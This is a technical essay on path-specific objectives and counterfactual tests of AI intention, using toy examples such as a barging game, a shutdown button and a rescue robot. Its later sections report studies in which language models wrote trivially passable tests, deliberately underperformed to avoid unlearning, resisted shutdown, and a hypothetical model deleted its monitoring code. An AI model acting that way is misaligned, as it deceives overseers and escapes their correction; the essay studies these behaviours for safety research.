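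The natural value also has drawbacks. A counterfactual-reward agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. If the agent is unsure what would have happened, it also has a reason to find out. Everitt and his co-authors note that this is often desirable, but that in a bad case the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. A fixed value that the agent can simply read does not create this reason to investigate, though neither value gives the agent a reason to *control* the variable.

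The proposals for recommender systems shifted from using a fixed state to using the state that would follow from inert posts. In the 2020 and 2021 versions by Carey and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues, the system's reward is the number of clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. In Carey's thesis, the reward is instead the number of clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts. The thesis version therefore includes any drift in the user's opinions that would have happened anyway, because of the news or conversations with friends, while the earlier versions exclude it. Carey describes all these solutions as imputing a "fixed value" to the variable. The value is fixed in the sense that the system's choice of posts cannot change it, but the opinions a user would hold after inert posts can still vary between users and over time.

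### Using the agent's own behaviour as the baseline

All these natural values need a baseline policy from outside the agent. Jessica Taylor's rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* does not need one. It draws one action from the agent's own policy to determine the channel variable, then independently draws a second action to determine everything else. A policy is optimal if it is a best response to its own effect on the channel, meaning that no other policy for the second draw would score higher while the first action is still drawn from the original policy.

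The post illustrates this with an AI system that has a shutdown button and four options. It can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which someone presses the button), or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If nobody presses the button, the return is the number of paperclips. If someone presses it, the return is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button first and 0 for the other two.

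No single option is optimal when the button's state is treated as given. If the system always makes 10 paperclips, the button is always pressed, and the system would score higher by shutting down at once. If it always shuts down at once, the button is never pressed, and the system would score higher by making paperclips. Let p be the probability of a press. Shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p), so the only stable policy chooses each half the time, which scores 5. The actual return is 0 every time, because the system makes no paperclips when the button is unpressed and shuts down too late when it is pressed. A replacement that is right on average can still pair each action with the wrong value of Z.

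A comment on the post describes another difficulty with Taylor's rule. A coin toss determines whether someone will press a button, and the AI system sees the result before choosing whether to make a paperclip or a staple. The paperclip is worth more if the button is pressed, and the staple is worth more if it isn't. The system ignores the coin under Taylor's rule, because the toss it sees carries no information about the toss in the separate draw. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this problem because it starts from the current state, which includes the coin.

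They also require that the substituted value not depend on the policy the agent is learning, a condition that Taylor's rule breaks by design. If it does depend on that policy, the target moves during training, and the usual guarantees that the algorithm will converge no longer apply.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, instead proposes a separate, pre-specified distribution over actions, a forerunner of the policy baseline. One commenter objects that such a baseline may predict poorly what will actually happen. In the commenter's example, if random actions would never lead anyone to press the shutdown button, the system will assign a high probability to the button being unpressed and will not check it.

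Another objection is that the formula in the reply *conditions* on the channel variable instead of intervening on it. An agent could enter a lottery and press the button whenever it loses. It would then have won in every case where the button is unpressed, so conditioning on an unpressed button makes winning look certain. The intervention do(Z = *unpressed*) doesn't change the odds of winning. U_{a,z} and U_{a,Z_ā} always replace the value of Z by intervention, so this trick does not work against them.

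### Cutting a path without a replacement

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), a more recent objective from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), removes the paths through all later states, so designers don't need to choose values for them. The agent is trained to maximise only the immediate reward for each action plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

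Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper uses the instrumental control incentive to compare an ordinary agent with a MONA agent. The ordinary agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones, while the MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the approval. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but MONA did not.

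MONA replaces the later states in the objective with the overseer's judgement, so it uses neither a controlled nor a natural value. In the barging game, the immediate reward for a push is 0, so the agent's choice depends on the overseer's approval. An overseer who objects to shoving people will score the push low, but one who considers only the ice cream may score it at 10, and the agent will then push. The method also leaves the agent with a motive to influence the overseer, and it gives up good long-term strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good.

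The source of the approval matters as much as the shape of the diagram. Carey discusses a Q-learning agent, which learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The diagram shows an incentive to control the future state if the analyst treats the whole system as the agent, but not if the analyst treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, even though the machine is the same. MONA also maximises a number available at the time of the action, but it requires that the approval not come from observing what the action led to. When Farquhar and colleagues let MONA's approval depend on outcomes, the agent could again learn multi-step strategies that earned reward in ways the designers did not want.

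## Which effect matches the question whether the agent would still act

Both replacements for Z remove the agent's incentive to control it, so choosing between them requires another criterion. One candidate is the counterfactual test of intention, which checks whether the agent would still act if a given effect of its action did not occur.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies this kind of test to Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. To check that Bob acted for the money, we can ask whether he would still have started the fire if it brought no payment, or if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. In both cases he would have left the garage alone. But he would still have started the fire if Alice's car was sure to survive, or if it was sure to be destroyed anyway.

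The questions are easy to confuse because they have the same answer here, though in other cases the answers differ. One is whether Bob would still act without the payment, and the other is whether he would still act if he got it for nothing.

### What "no impact" leaves open

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with a rough version of the test. An agent who does a intends an outcome if the agent would not have done a had a made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. If an action makes no difference to Z, then Z has the same value whether the agent does a or the alternative ā. The rough version leaves open which value that is, and there are three candidates:

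| Value of Z under both actions | Return from a | Return from ā | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ā would produce | E[U_{a,Z_ā}] | E[U_ā] | Natural (pure) direct effect |
| What a would produce | E[U_a] | E[U_{ā,Z_a}] | Total direct effect |
| A constant z | E[U_{a,z}] | E[U_{ā,z}] | Controlled direct effect |

When a is Bob's fire, the top row describes a world without the payment and the middle row a world where the payment is guaranteed. The bottom row can describe either, depending on the constant. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the middle row in their formal definition. The agent intends to affect Z by doing a if some alternative becomes at least as good as a once Z is guaranteed the value a would give it. The idea is that an agent who already has what it wanted from a has no further reason to do a.

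*The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on this definition. The guarantee version is still in use, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), for example, adopts it to distinguish deception from accidental misleading.

Carey noticed that nobody had studied the reverse question and defined both kinds of intent side by side. Suppose an agent chooses policy π\* over π′, and π\* has the higher expected return. For a single variable Z:

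- There is **additive intent** if E[U_{π′,Z_π\*}] ≥ E[U_π\*]. The alternative catches up once it comes with the same Z as the chosen policy.
- There is **subtractive intent** if E[U_{π\*,Z_π′}] ≤ E[U_π′]. The chosen policy loses its lead once it comes with the same Z as the alternative.

Both definitions use the causal model the agent believes in, which may be wrong. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his own model of the world the pedestrian was somebody else.

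### The match with the natural direct effect

The natural direct effect of moving from π′ to π\* is

NDE(π\*, π′) = E[U_{π\*,Z_π′}] − E[U_π′]

Subtractive intent requires the first term to be no larger than the second. So if π\* has the higher return, there is subtractive intent for Z taken alone exactly when this effect is zero or negative.

Additive intent uses the effect in the opposite direction:

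NDE(π′, π\*) = E[U_{π′,Z_π\*}] − E[U_π\*]

Here Z keeps its value under the chosen policy, and there is intent exactly when the effect is zero or positive. This effect is the total direct effect with its sign reversed, so additive intent means the total direct effect of choosing π\* is zero or negative.

If the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4, the fire returns 10 − 4 = 6 and leaving the garage alone returns 0. Without the payment, the fire would return −4, which is worse than 0, so Bob has subractive intent towards the insurance. If the insurer paid regardless, leaving the garage alone would return 10, which is better than 6, so he also has additive intent. The natural direct effect and the total direct effect are both −4, the value of the lost garage.

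Alice's car does not affect Bob's return. The fire returns 6 and leaving the garage alone returns 0, whether or not the car is destroyed. Both direct effects are therefore 6, so there is no intent of either kind, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

The answers can also differ. In the barging game, with the long way as the alternative, barging would return only 0.5 if the person were wherever the long way would have left them. That is less than the 1 from taking the long way, so there is subtractive intent. But if the person were sure to be in the river, the long way would still return 1, far below the 10 from barging, so there is no additive intent.

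Bob's story shows the opposite pattern if he owes a debt, paying it is worth 10 to him, and any further money is worth nothing. Either the insurance money or the sale of the plot to a buyer who wants the garage gone would cover the debt. Without the insurance, Bob would still burn the garage and sell the plot, for a return of 6. If the insurance money were guaranteed, he would leave the garage standing and have 10.

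| Choice and variable | Chosen action | Alternative | Chosen action, with the alternative's Z | Alternative, with the chosen action's Z | Subtractive intent | Additive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire; insurance | 6 | 0 | −4 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Fire; Alice's car | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | No | No |
| Barge, not long way; person's position | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Fire with a debt and a buyer; insurance | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 | No | Yes |

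The mediated interaction, which is the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect, explains when additive and subtractive intent can differ. If it is zero, as in the original garage fire, they always agree. For barging it is 9.5, and a positive interaction allows subtractive intent without additive intent. In the debt story it is −10 because Bob needs only one source of money, so there can be additive intent without subtractive intent.

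"Would the agent still act if the harm did not occur?" is the subtractive question because it removes the harm from the chosen action, so the natural direct effect matches it. Here the controlled direct effect with the payment fixed at zero is also −4, because the insurer pays Bob only if there is a fire.

Fixing Z at the harmful value also turns the test into the guarantee question of whether the agent would still act if the harm were certain anyway. If the payment is fixed at 10, setting the fire returns 6 and leaving the garage alone returns 10, which is the additive comparison.

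Subtractive intent is similar to an instrumental control incentive, but stricter. Suppose that, in the original story without the debt, clearing the site were itself worth 5 to Bob. The fire would return 11 with the payment and 1 without it. Bob has an incentive to control the payment, because it changes his return. But he would start the fire even without the payment, so he has no subtractive intent towards it.

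### When there are several reasons

Testing one variable at a time can miss reasons that matter only in combination. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would be enough to make her give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which she does not care about.

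Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. Giving returns 12 − 5 = 7, and keeping the money returns 0. If the tax deduction were guaranteed, keeping the money would return 4, and she would still give. The same is true of the other two benefits, so by the simple test she intended none of them. But if any two were guaranteed, keeping the money would return 8, and she would stop giving.

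Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count a variable as intended if it belongs to a minimal set that passes the test, meaning a set that would fail if any member were left out. Each pair of benefits is a minimal set, so the donor intends all three. The mailing list is in no minimal set, because any set that passes with it also passes without it. Carey applies the same rule to subtractive intent and gets the same result here, because giving still returns 3 if the donor loses one benefit, but −1 if she loses two.

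The search for minimal sets can be slow, since n variables have 2ⁿ subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is computationally intractable, but expect it to be manageable in practice because few outcomes usually matter to an agent.

Their definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, but not which *values* of those variables the agent intends. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the intended value to be the best one the agent thinks possible.

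*The Reasons that Agents Act* objects that this can include outcomes beyond the agent's control. In its example, a recommender system earns the most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The system cannot make anyone fall asleep, but the user falling asleep would still count as its intended outcome. The paper instead counts an outcome as intended only in the random circumstances where it has to be guaranteed for the alternative to do as well, and includes no more of these circumstances than necessary. If the surgeon's patient would have died either way, guaranteeing the death changes nothing, so the death was not intended. In the barging game, the agent likewise intends the person to be in the river only on days when they would otherwise have stayed on the path.

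### Which alternatives count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the chosen action with a **reference set** of alternatives. An example about a philanthropist called Daniel shows why the choice of set matters. Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. He can run a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, for a return of 8, run one that supports two schools and five clinics, for a return of 6, or do nothing, for a return of 0. He picks the first, and it seems natural to say that he intends to help both schools and clinics.

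Suppose the reference set contains everything else Daniel could do. If five schools were guaranteed, the other programme would return 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. The number of schools is therefore a minimal set by itself. If four clinics were guaranteed instead, the other programme would return only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and he would not switch. By this calculation, Daniel intends to help only the schools.

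If doing nothing is the only action in the reference set, he would stop giving only if both the five schools and the four clinics were guaranteed, for a return of 9. Both outcomes then correctly count as intended. For the reference set, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a default action, sometimes together with the action that society regards as moral.

The result in the barging game also depends on the reference set. With only the long way in the set, there is no additive intent, as the table showed. But the short way returns 10, the same as barging, once the person is sure to be in the river. If both alternatives are in the set, there is intent under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because only one alternative has to match the return from barging. Carey requires intent over *every* alternative in the set, so under that rule there is no additive intent, because the long way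 never matches that return.

Carey's appendix gives a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. They agree when there is a single alternative, but the proof assumes that what holds for the best alternative holds for all of them, and barging is a counterexample.

Subtractive intent does not have this problem in the barging game. Without its influence on the person's position, barging returns 0.5, which is less than the long way and equal to the short way. Barging therefore meets the definition of subtractive intent relative to both alternatives, though it does so for the short way only because the definition counts a tie. A designer who wants to use one baseline action can show that the push mattered by comparing barging with the long way alone.

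### What training guarantees

The match gives a guarantee about agents trained on the objective that sets Z to its natural value. Let a\* be an action that maximizes this objective.

1. The baseline ā was also available, so a\* scores at least as high: E[U_{a\*,Z_ā}] ≥ E[U_{ā,Z_ā}].
2. Under ā, Z has the value Z_ā anyway, so U_{ā,Z_ā} is simply U_ā.
3. Therefore E[U_{a\*,Z_ā}] ≥ E[U_ā].

The natural direct effect of a\* relative to ā is thus zero or positive, meaning that a\* would do at least as well as ā even without its influence on Z. If a\* would do strictly better, the agent has no subtractive intent towards Z relative to ā.

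Fixing Z at a constant z gives a different guarantee. If a\* has the highest score with Z fixed at z, then E[U_{a\*,z}] ≥ E[U_{ā,z}]. So a\* is worth doing if Z is always z, but it may not be if Z takes the value it would have had under the baseline. For example, the agent that may barge because training fixed the person's position at *river* gets an actual return of 10. Without its influence on the person's position, it would get 0.5, less than the 1 it could have had by taking the long way. The push does not raise its training score, but its plan has a higher actual return than the baseline only because of the push.

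The guarantee also holds for a constant wherever the controlled and natural direct effects agree. In the original garage fire, for instance, setting the fire scores 4 less than leaving the garage alone, whatever value the designer gives the insurance.

The guarantee for the natural value still has several gaps. One arises when two options tie, as pushing first and setting off on the long way at once do in the undiscounted, step-by-step barging game. An agent that breaks the tie by pushing will find the short way open and collect 10. Its influence on the person's position then accounts for its whole advantage, so it has subtractive intent. A small penalty for each extra step, or a rule that the agent follows the baseline when scores tie, would prevent this.

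The guarantee also covers only some alternatives. It extends from ā to any action b that leaves Z as ā would have (Z_b = Z_ā), because a\* scored at least as high as b with Z at that value, but it can fail if b itself changes Z. Suppose the baseline is to do nothing, and the agent can earn 5 by photographing the person on the path, or 3 by running past and knocking them into the river. The photograph would earn nothing if the person were in the river. The trained agent takes the photograph, and it has subtractive intent over running past, because the photograph earns more only if the person stays out of the river. This kind of intent is harmless, since the agent only leaves the person alone.

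A larger gap appears when several reasons together lead an agent to act. If a designer trains the donor with only the tax deduction held at its baseline value of zero, giving still scores 8 − 5 = 3, so she gives. But the deduction is part of a minimal set, so she intends it by Carey's full definition. To stop her giving, the designer would have to hold two of the benefits at their baseline values.

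The natural value does not rule out additive intent either. In the debt story, Bob scores 6 for the fire even with the insurance held at its baseline value, because he can sell the plot. He burns the garage, although he would not have if the insurance had been guaranteed. Fixing the payment at 10 would stop him, but doing the same in the barging game means fixing the person's position at *river*, which leaves the agent free to push. A designer who cares about both questions cannot answer them with one replacement.

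### Intention tests on language models

The definitions so far need the agent's return function, which nobody can read off a trained language model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore proposes a behavioural version of the guarantee test. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If so, the agent intended the outcome.

The paper proves that this version agrees with the one based on returns under two conditions. The agent must behave optimally however the environment changes, and it must choose its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. An agent that is indifferent once it has what it wanted may keep its original policy, in which case the experimenter will miss the intention.

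The paper applies the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far end still ran there when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for going to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped for the coin.

The paper also includes a few demonstrations with GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. The change in its answer suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. In another exchange, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

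In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

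More recent work treats these tests as a practical part of investigating AI systems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code used to monitor it. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way around the filter.

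Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why did my model do that?*, looked for motives by editing the situations models faced. In one experiment, Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's fundraising email to investors. A file showed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs.

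When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35 per cent. When they stated that investors faced no financial risk, it fell only to 54 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden on its own lowered the rate only from 65 to 59 per cent, but once most of the other reasons were gone, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent. As with the donor, a reason can matter even though removing it alone changes little.

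These edits do not all correspond to the same question. Telling the model that investors are safe is close to a guarantee test, because they will then be safe whether or not the model discloses anything. Removing the surveillance of people changes the facts the model is reacting to. A strict subtractive test would keep those facts and remove only what disclosure could achieve.

The closest thing to this in the study is a change of recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, but in 29 per cent of those to a reporter and 11 per cent of those to landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that part of its motive was to protect people with a financial stake. But the recipient also affects what is appropriate to put in an email, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosure.

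Editing a prompt may also fail to change what the model believes. In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a document stating that developers would make it unlearn material if it scored above 50 per cent on a mathematics test. It deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs, which looked like self-preservation. Edits that kept the threat but made it clear that the user had not asked for a poor score reduced this to 4.2 per cent. Adding just one sentence, which said that the user wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, reduced it only to 34.9 per cent. R1's written reasoning showed that it had read the sentence and found reasons to disregard it. An experimenter who had tried only that sentence might have concluded that misunderstanding explained much less of the behaviour.

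In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, finding that it stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt clearly stated that shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for revealing prompt edits. Their system finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, proposes edits and measures the effect of each over 30 responses. Tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help another AI system predict the results any better than reading the transcript did, so for now there is no obvious substitute for running the experiment.

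Other researchers start from what a model writes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false, and measures deceptive intention separately from deceptive behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows why the separation matters with the example of a system that tosses two coins. One decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. Sometimes it says it will trade and hide the fact, but nothing in the system aims to deceive anyone. A counterfactual test correctly finds no intention to deceive here, because the coins would fall the same way if the deception were guaranteed or impossible.

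Language models are harder to judge because there is no independent record of their motives to check the answer against. *Model Incrimination* studied six environments in which models behaved worryingly, and relied instead on several independent experiments that supported the same explanation.

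## Harms that might occur whatever the agent does

The counterfactual test of intention depends on what it means for a harm not to occur. It can mean that the harm does not occur at all, so that nobody ends up in the river for any reason. This reading sets Z to a constant at no harm. It can also mean only that the agent's action does not cause the harm, which sets Z to Z_ā. Pearl uses this second reading when he removes the headaches a drug causes but leaves the ones patients would have had anyway.

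The difference matters when judging what an undertaker intends. Nobody would open a funeral parlour in a town where people never died, so on the first reading an undertaker intends the deaths that keep the business going. On the second reading, the undertaker doesn't intend those deaths, because an undertaker would still open the parlour even if doing so caused none. The two readings agree when the effect can come only from the agent's action, as Bob's insurance payment does. The more often the harm happens without that action, the more the readings differ.

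### Unprovoked falls in the barging game

With a 5 per cent chance of a slip, the short way returned 0.5 on average if the agent left the person alone, so it was not worth trying. Suppose instead that the person falls in unprovoked 20 per cent of the time. (This figure is invented too.) The agent has to choose a plan before it can see whether the person will fall, and the baseline is the long way. The table shows the average score of each plan:

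| Person's position used in the score | Long way | Short way as found | Barge, then short way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual position (ordinary return) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Always *path* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always *river* | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Where the long way would leave them (Z_long) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the short way as found gives a reward of 10 on one day in five and 0 on the other four, an average of 2. Barging still gives 10, so an ordinary reward maximiser still barges.

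With the position fixed at *path*, the short way is closed even on days when the person falls in. Both plans that use it score 0, so the agent takes the long way. It earns 1 a day instead of the average of 2 it could have earned by trying the short way. This makes nobody safer, because the person falls in on one day in five whichever of these two routes the agent takes.

With the position fixed at *river*, the short way is always open and both plans score 10. That score is five times the true value of taking the short way as found, and the agent would choose this plan over the long way even if the person almost never fell.

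Under the natural value, the short way as found scores 2, which is also its actual return, because trying the short way has no effect on the person. Barging also scores 2, because it gets no credit for moving anyone. If the chance of a fall is p, both plans score 10p, and the agent stops taking the long way once p exceeds 10 per cent. An ordinary reward maximiser with no means of pushing anyone would switch at the same point.

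### Indifference is not aversion

The tie at 2 means the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer either pushing the person or leaving them alone. If the agent breaks the tie by tossing a coin, the person ends up in the river on 60 per cent of days instead of 20.

Unlike an agent with an aversion to pushing people, this one would give up no reward to avoid it. If pushing past the person also saved time worth 0.1 on each trip, it would score 2.1 and the agent would push every day.

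Following the baseline whenever scores are equal does not resolve this tie, because the baseline is the long way and neither tied plan takes it. Penalizing the push itself can make the short way as found better than barging. The penalty must exceed 8 with the ordinary return, but any positive penalty is enough with the natural value.

A penalty for the *harm* has no such effect. Suppose the designer subtracts 11 from the return whenever the person is in the river. With the ordinary return, the short way as found becomes the best plan, at −0.2, compared with −1 for barging and −1.2 for the long way. With the natural value, the person is in the river on the same 20 per cent of days whichever plan the agent considers. Every plan therefore loses 2.2, and the short way as found and barging still tie, now at −0.2. With the position fixed at *path*, the penalty never applies.

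Replacing Z removes the agent's reasons to avoid the harm as well as its reasons to seek it. A designer who wants to keep the penalty has to calculate it from the person's actual position and use the replacement only for the rest of the return. Barging then scores 2 − 11 = −9, and the short way as found still scores −0.2. This restores an incentive to control the person's position, but to protect the person.

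### When the agent sees the fall first

Now suppose the agent sees whether the person has fallen before it chooses. If so, Z_long is *river*, and the three plans score 1, 10 and 10. If not, Z_long is *path*, and the plans score 1, 0 and 0. The agent takes the short way after a fall and the long way otherwise, for an average return of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

The tie is also harmless if the agent sees whether the person falls before it chooses. Barging and the short way still score the same when the person is already in the river, but then there is nobody on the path to push. If someone is on the path, barging scores 1 less than the long way. In the earlier version, the agent was indifferent to pushing only because it had to choose without knowing whether the short way would be open.

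If the constant stays at *path* whatever happens, the agent takes the long way round even when it can see that the short way is clear. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed state that the designer resets at each decision. They think designers will want an agent to respond to accidents in this way in many cases, but not all.

The natural value allows this only if it depends on what the agent has seen. If the designer draws the person's position with a 20 per cent chance of *river* regardless of the day's events, both short-way plans score 2 even when the agent can see the person standing on the path. The agent then either walks up to a closed path or pushes the person.

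A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* wanted an AI system with a shutdown button to show the same combination of responsiveness and restraint. If people seem about to press the button, the system should infer that something is wrong with its goal and start winding down safely, but it should not try to influence whether they press it. Taylor's rule fails here for the same reason it failed with the coin toss.

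### What to compare the push with

In the version where the agent chooses without seeing the fall, most people would say that an agent that barges intends to put the person in the river, since the push has no other use. Whether the counterfactual test gives the same answer depends on the alternative to barging.

Compared with the long way, the natural direct effect of barging is 2 − 1 = 1. Barging would have been worth choosing even if the push had moved nobody, so by this comparison the agent would still have barged and did not intend the harm. When the chance of a fall was 5 per cent, the same comparison gave −0.5, which implied that the agent did intend the harm. The push is identical in both versions, so the verdict has changed only because an accident that the agent has nothing to do with has become more likely.

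Comparing "barge, then short way" with the long way changes both the push and the route. At 20 per cent, the short way is worth trying on its own merits, which are large enough to hide the fact that the push had only one purpose.

Trying the short way as the agent finds it differs from barging only in that the agent doesn't push the person. It leaves the person wherever the long way would have left them, so the natural scores are still 2 and 2, and the direct effect is zero. The actual returns are 10 and 2, so the whole difference of 8 comes from moving the person, which counts as subtractive intent under the test. With this alternative, the guarantee test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* also gives a result of intent, as it did when slips were rarer.

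If the position is fixed at *path*, barging scores 1 less than the long way, so by this test the agent that barges intends the fall, without any change of alternative. But the short way as found also scores 1 less, so an agent that leaves the person alone and merely takes a chance on the path being clear counts as intending the fall just as much as one that pushes.

Using the natural value rules out that mistake. If an action has no effect on Z, then Z_a and Z_ā are the same, and U_{a,Z_ā} equals the actual return U_a. An action that was better than the alternative therefore remains better in the test, and the agent is not blamed for a harm it did not cause.

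When the alternative is the short way as found, it scores the same as the push under all three replacements. Both score 0 at *path*, 10 at *river*, and 2 at the natural value. The scores match because a push in this game affects the return only by moving the person, so it is worth nothing once something else determines where the person is. For judging the push, the choice of alternative matters more than the choice of replacement.

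Training on the natural value guarantees only that the agent's plan compares favourably with the baseline. The baseline here is the long way, so barging easily passes this comparison. To find out whether a trained agent uses the person's position, a designer should compare its plan with the most similar plan that leaves the person alone, which may not be the training baseline.

### Fires the robot did not start

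The strongest argument for using the natural value comes from agents whose job is to deal with harm. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for rescuing people from a burning building and loses 1 for each night on patrol, and a fire breaks out on one night in five. Its expected reward is 0 if it stays in its dock, 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 if it patrols, and 9 if it starts a fire and then rescues everyone. The designer does not want the robot to start fires, and so makes the outbreak of a fire the designated variable.

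If the constant is *no fire*, patrolling scores −1 and the robot stays in its dock. If the constant is *fire*, patrolling scores 9, and the robot would patrol every night even in a town with one fire every thousand nights, where patrols lose 0.99 on average. With the natural value, patrolling scores 1, its true average value. Starting a fire also scores 1, so the designer still needs a small penalty for arson to break the tie.

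If the designer updated the constant when the alarm went off, the robot would leave its dock for a fire that was already burning. But it would not patrol, charge its battery or fill its water tank beforehand, because until the alarm sounds it plans as though there will never be a fire.

Using the natural value also requires choosing the variable carefully. If the designated variable is whether the building is *still burning* at the end of the night, instead of whether a fire breaks out, the robot earns nothing for putting the fire out, because its score is calculated as if the building burned as it would have without the robot.

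Similar problems arise when the designated variable is a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences change over time. One scores everything by the user's initial preferences, which amounts to holding the variable constant. Another scores each step by the preferences the user would have had by then if the system had done nothing, which sets the variable to a natural value.

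Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that maximises his initial preferences is likely to encourage these ways of thinking, even if he was bound to question them later. They call this result "lock-in". Such a chatbot is the counterpart of a robot that plans for a world without fires. The natural value of his preferences would include his later doubts.

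### When the baseline contains the harm

The natural value has a corresponding weakness, because what would have happened under the baseline may be bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses this for penalties that compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving on a highway would probably crash. Measuring from the moment the agent was switched on doesn't help either, since the agent may have taken over from a human driver while the car was moving.

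The same baseline would spoil a path-specific objective. Suppose a delivery car earns a reward only if it arrives intact, and the designer makes crashing the designated variable. If the baseline is to do nothing, the natural value is a crash, so every route scores zero and the agent has no basis for choosing one. With the constant *no crash*, the agent can pick the fastest route, but it still has no reason to drive carefully because its score is computed as if the car never crashes. If the agent is supposed to prevent a harm, the designer should not make that harm the designated variable under either method.

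One response is to choose a better baseline, such as staying in lane and braking gently to a stop. Lindner and colleagues agree that experts can sometimes write a policy known to be safe, but note that this takes time and is not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control tasks as an open problem.

When the harm is a change in people's preferences, it may be hard even to tell that the baseline contains it. Carroll and colleagues warn that the natural course of someone's preferences is not guaranteed to be good. If a user's friends were gradually drawing him into conspiracy theories, a recommender that used the natural value of his preferences would come to score posts by a conspiracy theorist's standards, while one that used a constant set at his original opinions would keep scoring them by those opinions.

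But how well a constant works depends on when it is taken. In one example, Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 in his natural state and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, his initial preferences favour conspiracy content, so the system keeps showing it to him and would try to draw him back in if he lost interest. The natural value works better here. Bob returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, so conspiracy content counts as bad at every step after the first.

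A designer could avoid both problems by setting the constant at *no harm*, whatever the user's opinions are now or would have become. This is easy in the barging game, since everyone agrees that the person is better off on the path than in the river. With political opinions, the designer must decide which are harmless, and the difficulty of ranking opinions this way was one reason for using a path-specific objective.

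Carroll and colleagues also propose accepting an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by *every* set of preferences the user might come to have. In the barging game, with positions in place of preferences, a plan would have to do at least as well as the long way at both *path* and *river*. The short way as found fails at *path*, so the agent always takes the long way. The rescue robot would likewise stay in its dock, since patrolling is a waste on a night without a fire. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings their rule allows only inaction.

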